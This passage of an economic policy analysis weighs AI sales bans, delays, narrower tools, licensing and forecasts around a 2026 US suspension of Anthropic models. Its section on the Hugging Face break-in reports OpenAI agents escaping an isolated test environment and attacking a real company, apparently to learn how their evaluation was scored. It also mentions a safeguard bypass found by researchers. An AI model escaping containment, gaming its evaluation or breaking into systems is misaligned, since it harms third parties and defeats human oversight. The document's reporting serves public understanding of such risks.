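Here μ is the probability currently assigned to the technology being dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the example, these start at 20, 5 and 50 per cent. Their product is only 0.5 per cent a year, but it is multiplied by a permanent loss.

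Each year without a disaster lowers the probability people assign to the technology being dangerous, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The sectors with the least potential damage should therefore switch to it first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

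If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption because it makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. By the paper's formula, the safest sectors should start after roughly 9 years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one, so faster growth means the first sectors adopt earlier and the last adopt later.

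These dates are a poor timetable for AI because the new technology in the example starts out no more productive than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from it in the first year. A frontier model is useful on the day it goes on sale. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution and accept that faster adoption could be best if other rules can prevent misuse.

Their most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger just by waiting, even if they barely use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only in real use. Suppose that in each of two equally important periods, AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 5. Without any learning, AI is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If people learn from use and can stop, full adoption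 is worthwhile up to 33 per cent, because the first period works as an experiment. If they learn but can't stop, they should adopt it fully at once only below 11 per cent.

The argument for delay depends heavily on whether a government can reverse a release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, though a shutdown can't undo an attack that has already happened. No one can recall weights once they are published. The two models together support more caution about releasing open weights than about selling API access.

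### Jones: growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the extreme case in which AI might kill everyone. In the simplest version, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Jones made up both figures for illustration.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk therefore has a yearly cost equal to 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent, and society should stop at once.

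As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so they should eventually stop even at the lower risk. The timing depends on how much they still value extra money. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling (a risk aversion of 2 in the usual formula), society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

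In a second version, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. It should accept a risk of at most about 5 per cent if its risk aversion is 2, or about 2 per cent if its risk aversion is 3. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to between 25 and 30 per cent, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending on safety, which the first paper left out. American policymakers typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified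 even if future generations are given no weight. That is around $300 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales.

By Jones's reasoning, a sales ban that removed a sizeable part of an extinction risk would be well worth its direct cost. But Jones compares using AI with not using it, whereas under a ban on selling one model, other companies would keep selling theirs and the seller could go on building stronger ones.

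Another objection is that halting progress also carries risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, progress can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They find that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. In an earlier version (2024), they allowed exceptions, such as extreme policy failures. Their argument is about technology in general, so it counts more against halting all progress than against delaying one model for a month.

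### What a delay buys

Extending a delay is worthwhile as long as each extra month prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a model would do $1 billion of expected harm if it went on sale today, and each month of delay costs $100 million. If repairs and testing halve the remaining harm every month, the first three months prevent $500 million, $250 million and $125 million of harm. The fourth would prevent only about $63 million, so the government should allow the sale after three months.

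If the harm instead fell by 90 per cent a month, a one-month delay would be enough. If it fell by only 5 per cent a month, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern on a much larger scale. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, and the longest delays make sense when progress is at an intermediate rate.

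Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a developer has built a powerful system, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If this holds for frontier models, it is another reason to prefer briefly delaying a model's launch to recalling it afterward.

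Bostrom's paper is controversial because it counts only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die of old age during a long delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its support for moving fast "abhorrent". Counting future generations would favour longer delays if they reduced the risk of extinction.

A delay makes software safer only if people use it to find flaws, write fixes and install them. The June order at first took Mythos 5 away from the partners who could do this work, so its 18 days improved security less than the same delay would have if those partners had kept the model.

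Delay also loses value once a rival offers the same ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer that stops development alone, and finds that its closest follower overtakes it after about 12 months. A sales ban can lose its value sooner, because a rival only has to match the restricted model's dangerous ability. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, Zhipu's model had matched it at one kind of cyberattack.

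Waiting for information makes sense only if the information could change the decision. A government that has already decided to approve a model, or never to approve it, gains nothing from another month of testing. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, a system with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes 80 per cent of the time. A few such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish between these two.

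### The company can still use the model

A ban on sales usually leaves the developer free to use the model internally. Its staff could write software, look for security flaws and build the next model with a tool that nobody else has. The longer the ban lasts, the further ahead the developer could get.

The developer could also move its customers' computing power to research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) describes a frontier developer that, at full speed, uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. If a ban moved the whole customer share to capability research, the computing power for that research would rise by 90 per cent. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, progress would then be about 38 per cent faster. Moving the customer share to safety research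 instead would give that work ten times as much computing power as before. A government that bans sales because it fears future models should therefore pay attention to how the developer uses the freed computing power.

Keeping a model secret also prevents customers, journalists and independent researchers from looking for problems in it. Amazon found the bypass in Fable 5 during launch week, after Anthropic and reportedly the government had tested the model. If Gans is right that some harms appear only in real use, a ban delays their discovery until the model goes on sale.

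Supporters of restrictions argue that fewer users means fewer chances of misuse. If one user in 10 million would attempt a serious attack, a model with 200 million users has 20 potential attackers. A company with 5,000 employees probably has none, and it can check its employees' backgrounds and record what they do.

This reply is convincing about misuse by strangers, which was the main public reason for the June order. It is weaker if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. The failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to its model for long tasks, for example, involved no customers. A sales ban also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights. A government could keep some of the scrutiny by letting outside researchers test the model during the ban, at little extra risk if it vets them.

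### Narrower tools

A ban that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than a narrower measure. In the invented example, suppose the chance of an attack is 4 per cent, so that the ban saves $1 billion at a cost of $800 million. Now suppose a filter on dangerous requests has a 40 per cent chance of preventing the attack, compared with 50 per cent for the ban, and costs users and the seller only $100 million. The filter saves $800 million, for a net gain of $700 million, compared with $200 million for the ban. The ban would justify its extra cost only if it were far more reliable than the filter.

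| Tool | Harm it can prevent | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sale | Misuse by customers, until rivals catch up | All general use of the model |
| Staged access | Attacks on flaws that defenders can fix first | Some weeks or months of general use |
| Limit on a capability | Misuse of that capability, while the filters hold | Legitimate work that the filters block |
| Liability and insurance | Harm that the seller can foresee and pay for | Products that the seller no longer dares to launch |
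| Tax on use | Uses worth less to the customer than the tax | Some harmless uses, if the tax covers them too |
| Limit on training | Dangers from future models | Better models later |

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues for staged access. In its model, the regulator either allows a release at once or first requires a test with a limited group and uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. The paper cites Project Glasswing as a real case of such a test. The group must be large enough for the test to produce information. For example, if a test needed a million users to be certain of doing so, and the chance rose with the square root of the group's size, a test with 10,000 users would have only a 10 per cent chance.

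*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes that regulators cap how fast a company may expand a technology and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The paper proves that no other rule has a better worst-case outcome when the company may know things the regulator doesn't. A company that goes slower than the cap does so because it sees a benefit in waiting, and the public shares in that benefit.

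Capability limits suit a general-purpose model especially well, because most customers don't want the dangerous ability. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a related rule that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and makes high-risk sectors wait. To apply this rule to API access, the seller would need to know what each customer was doing.

Liability lets sales continue but makes the seller pay for any damage. Anthropic, with $147 billion available at the end of September 2026, could pay for a $50 billion attack but not for a $5 trillion one. It would also be hard to prove which model an attacker had used. Insurance could spread the cost and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Strict liability can also discourage companies from developing useful products. Gans cites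 a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a threat of wider liability.

Taxes have a similar weakness if the seller is more optimistic than the government. Suppose a seller must pay the full $50 billion if an attack happens. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 2 per cent would expect the seller to treat this as a $1 billion cost, but a seller that puts it at 0.1 per cent would treat it as $50 million. Charging for use in advance avoids this problem, but Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the regulator still can't set the right tax without knowing what the developer believes. A single tax rate for everyone also can't deter the most dangerous uses if they are also the most profitable.

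Limits on training address the fear that the next model will escape human control, which a sales ban does little to ease. They do nothing about misuse of a model already on sale. One proposal that Gan examines would pause work on better models and use all the computing to serve customers. Another would make researchers work with models that are several months old.

Gan also tests a plan in which a developer first uses all its computing power for safety research and then resumes development. In the main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13 per cent of it over five years. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of it is enough and the five-year loss falls to about 4 per cent. These figures rest on one forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how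 much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Licensing and new companies

Meeting a licence requirement costs a small company almost as much as a large one. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests and staff and takes two months. For Anthropic, the $20 million is about 0.1 per cent of one quarter's revenue. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that already spends $10 million a month would use up $40 million, two-thirds of its money, before selling anything. Many investors would expect this and not fund the company.

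Fewer new companies would mean higher prices and, if the government later withdrew a licensed model, fewer substitutes for customers. Licensing could therefore raise the economic cost of every future restriction. Established sellers may welcome the rules because they would face less competition. Lancieri warns in *AI regulation* that companies can use regulation to protect their interests.

Still, more competitors don't always make the public safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that existential risk depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape how developers trade speed against safety. A licensing requirement could reduce the risk by keeping a careless company out of the race, or increase it by keeping out a careful one.

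The government can make it easier for new sellers to enter the market by requiring licences only for models with dangerous abilities, charging small companies less, and letting a new seller start with a limited number of customers while the review continues. Small companies shouldn't be exempt from the safety tests, because a very capable model is dangerous whatever the size of its maker. A firm deadline for the government's decision would probably help them most.

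## What leads a government to restrict sales, and how likely it is

In June 2026 the US government went from a phone call about Fable 5 to a formal order in about a day, too fast for anyone to have weighed the costs and benefits carefully. Officials were reacting to a particular event, and similar events will probably prompt future restrictions, although governments also have strong reasons not to restrict sales.

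### What prompts a restriction

A jump in AI models' hacking ability has changed American policy more than any other factor. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden administration order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Sixteen months later, the White House was considering reviewing models before release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, attributes the change to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Officials later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities.

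Anthropic's own warnings may have made officials more nervous. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the June order on Dario Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. LeCun is partly right, because a company that has called a model too dangerous to release will struggle to convince officials that a way past its safeguards is harmless. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had rated it below its "critical" level of cyber risk.

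The June order followed a report that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass safeguards. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, officials may have reacted strongly to a narrow finding partly to show that they took the order seriously.

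Copying by foreign rivals is a less well-documented reason for restricting sales. FutureSearch cites a Semafor report of suspicions that Chinese developers were distilling Anthropic's models. According to Gizmodo, The Information reported in June that officials had spent months considering a system of federal control over AI models that would be based on export law. No restriction on an American model is publicly known to have been imposed mainly because of copying.

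Conflict between a company and the government seems to make officials less patient when something else goes wrong. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. Officials also complained that they had been told Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch within 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that, by the company's account, Amodei himself was in touch in 75 minutes. It attributes the wider conflict to Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House.

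Conflict with the government had not been enough on its own to take a model off the market. Anthropic kept selling to the public for months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. On 5 June, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology (Chatham House), but that directive affected only government customers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

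The fifth possible trigger is an AI system acting outside its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

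The attack lasted for days, and OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

State officials responded more forcefully than the White House. Park reports that on the same day the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation, Republican attorneys general from at least 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August.

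California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which Bonta argues makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

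The lawsuit could lead to a sales restriction if a judge barred OpenAI from releasing models until they met certain conditions. An order to give up profits could also discourage the company from selling a model, much as liability would.

No government is known to have taken OpenAI's products off sale over the July break-in, which was an attack on a real company. Anthropic had two models taken off sale in June over a demonstration that harmed nobody. One good reason for the difference is that OpenAI's agents were in a test, so stopping sales to customers would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI also had better relations with the administration and had complied with its request to limit GPT-5.6. It is hard to tell how much this helped, but the two cases suggest that the seriousness of an incident is a poor predictor of whether a restriction follows.

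### What holds governments back

American officials talk most about China. A week after the June order, Trump told Axios (2026) that he did not want to shut down Anthropic, because the United States was beating China "by a lot". He said "the good far outweighs the bad" and promised his administration would deal with the harmful part. When the government partly relaxed the order, a Commerce Department spokesman said it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Wingrove and Metz).

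Neither of them mentioned share prices or investment. Fox Business reported that the Treasury was becoming more involved partly because of its knowledge of markets, which is some indirect evidence that officials considered these. President Emmanuel Macron of France made the economic argument more openly. He warned that an American power to "turn off the switch overnight" would also damage America's own AI companies, which are worth trillions (Financial News (2026)). Macron wants Europe to depend less on those companies, so he had his own reasons to emphasize the risk.

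The government's use of the models gives it a reason to keep their makers in business. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, even though the company is fighting the Pentagon in court (Chatham House). But this does little to protect public access, because officials can exempt themselves from a restriction. In June, government agencies got Mythos 5 back while the public was still waiting for Fable 5.

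Lobbying has weakened at least one restriction. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, reportedly cut from 90 after companies lobbied (Chatham House). At the rate of decline estimated earlier, a 30-day delay would reduce a model's lifetime income by about 19 per cent, and a 90-day delay by nearly half. But companies do not always lobby for less regulation. By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for a formal review process to replace case-by-case decisions (Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic* (2026)).

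Officials with weak legal authority can still restrict sales if no one challenges them. Within days of the June order, export-control experts argued that the government lacked the authority to issue it, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). But Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its customer Legion dropped its lawsuit. Gizmodo pointed out that, without a challenge from Anthropic, the administration could use the same argument to require licences across the industry.

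### Why the government reversed itself in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it, such as a foreign military. The wording implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June. Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the government could explain part of the drop, but a filter against one bypass would do little to stop a Chinese agency from opening an account under a false name.

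Officials also seem to have changed their minds about what safeguards can do. By 20 June they had conceded that no model could fully prevent bypasses, according to FutureSearch (2026). They were working with Anthropic on a scale for rating the severity of bypasses, which would also help decide when the government should intervene (Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026)). This explanation is fairly convincing, because Anthropic had no way to meet the original demand.

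Better relations probably helped too. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes personality clashes and poor communication, and cites a US official who said Anthropic had come to understand that it needed to be on the government's side. Anthropic also changed its negotiators, which fits this account. Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit in France that week and came away thinking he was "nice" and "smart". Asked whether he considered Anthropic or Amodei a national security threat, Trump told Axios, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." But the order stayed in force for 11 days after this interview, so officials evidently wanted more than better relations.

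Pressure from allies is a weaker explanation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned against relying too much on American providers (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*), and the European Union made a similar argument. But Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that the G7 leaders' lunch on AI had not addressed the suspension "head-on" (Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026)). When the government first relaxed the order, it allowed only American institutions to use Mythos 5, which would have done little to satisfy allies.

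Security experts do not seem to have persuaded officials directly either. One researcher had assessed Amazon's findings for Anthropic, and the administration dismissed that researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Legion's lawsuit came three days before the partial reversal, but the talks were already making progress. Competition with China fits what officials said, but it doesn't explain the timing, since the United States was competing with China just as hard on 12 June.

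The most likely explanation is that both sides wanted a deal, and the filter and commitments made one possible. Anthropic was preparing for its IPO, and Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that government hostility could have hindered the offering. With a deal, officials could say they had made the models safer without having to defend a long shutdown.

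### How well people predicted the end of the order

FutureSearch's first estimate was too pessimistic. On 18 June it gave a median return date of 22 July for Fable 5, with an 80 per cent range from late June to 31 January 2027. The model returned on 1 July, within the range but three weeks before the median.

Two days later FutureSearch forecast when Anthropic would restore Fable 5 to general availability for US-based customers, a narrower question than its original one. Its median estimate was 2 July, one day after the actual date, and it gave a 10 per cent chance that restoration would come after 28 August. It expected access to be easier to restore for American customers than for foreign ones, but both regained it at the same time. On 23 June it moved its median for the original question to 9 July, which was further from the actual date than its US estimate.

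People also bet on the date in prediction markets, where a contract's price is a rough probability. One Polymarket contract was worded "Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?" (Orrery, 2026). Octagon AI (2026) lists market odds for several other dates, and Orrery (2026) recorded a 75-point jump in a contract that expired on 3 July.

The table gives the Brier score for these odds, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

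| Fable 5 back for US customers | Date of odds | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 July (FutureSearch) | Before 19 June | 74% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Before 1 July (Octagon AI) | About 23 June | 36% | No | 0.13 |
| Before 10 July (Octagon AI) | About 23 June | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
| By 30 June (Orrery) | 24 June | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| By 3 July (Orrery) | 30 June | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

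Four of the five forecasts were more accurate than a coin toss, but they all concern one event, so they are weak evidence of how well traders would predict the next order. The last row shows that about a day before Fable 5 returned, traders saw only a one-in-four chance that it would be back by 3 July. Customers planning around a restriction may therefore get very little warning that it is about to end.

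### The chance of another restriction

On 18 June, FutureSearch also gave an 85 per cent chance that a Mythos-class model would be available and unsuspended on 21 May 2027. The chance of another suspension order could be higher than 15 per cent, because an order could be imposed and lifted before that date. One 18-day suspension a year, for example, would keep a model off the market on only 5 per cent of days. In a later forecast, FutureSearch named a government-ordered suspension as the main risk but noted that it would have to coincide with the date in the question.

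FutureSearch also put a 22 per cent chance on a scenario called "entanglement", up from 10 per cent before the order. In this scenario, friction with the government becomes permanent, Anthropic's best models stay under restriction or control, and its IPO slips to late 2027 or 2028. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the full scenario can no longer happen, though lasting government control still could.

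Past events give only a rough idea of how likely another formal order is. The US government has recalled a model from general sale once. That is one recall in the four years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or 0.25 a year, and one in the eight months since the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 1.5 a year. Assuming that recalls happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−rate), which is 22 per cent using the longer period and 78 per cent using the shorter.

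The lower figure is probably closer to the true chance of another recall. Officials now see many models before release, so they can raise objections before customers depend on them. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 met any public obstacle in November. But one serious bypass in a model on general sale could quickly make the higher figure look more reasonable.

A government is much more likely to privately ask a company to delay or limit a model than to order a recall. Such requests need no clear legal power, cause less public disruption and have already worked with OpenAI. Outsiders may never learn about some of them, which would make forecasts about them hard to score.

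The likelihood of mandatory licensing is harder to judge. The administration denies that it requires permission for releases, and several bills in Congress would take different approaches. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that the limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. That concern will probably make a licensing law hard to pass unless there is a major incident. An indefinite ban on all new models looks much less likely, because officials would have to accept large losses to investors and give up the lead over China that Trump cites as a reason not to shut down even one company.

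### Plans for international restrictions

If only one country restricts its models, customers and attackers can switch to models from elsewhere. An international agreement could reduce this problem, but it would also make each restriction harder on ordinary users, who would have fewer substitutes.

The most prominent current plan is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

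- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

None of these guardrails requires a government to restrict sales, but each could support a restriction. For example, if countries agreed that people must be able to step in, a government could block the sale of a model that failed a test of human control. The effect would depend on who ran the test and what happened after a failure, and Burnham has specified neither. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

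Tests may not yet be good enough for such a rule. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A government could restrict powerful models until better tests exist, or allow them because nobody can show that they are dangerous.

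Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but he needs agreement from G20 countries that want different things, including the United States and China. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration prefers agreements with individual countries and finds a global pause in AI development, which Anthropic again called for in June, unacceptable. Burnham wants AI to "create good jobs and drive growth", so the compact is unlikely to begin with a ban.

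A narrower arrangement among allies may be easier to reach. In June, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. The scheme would protect allies from another sudden cutoff only if the United States promised not to withdraw access without warning. Countries outside the scheme would have more reason to use Chinese models.
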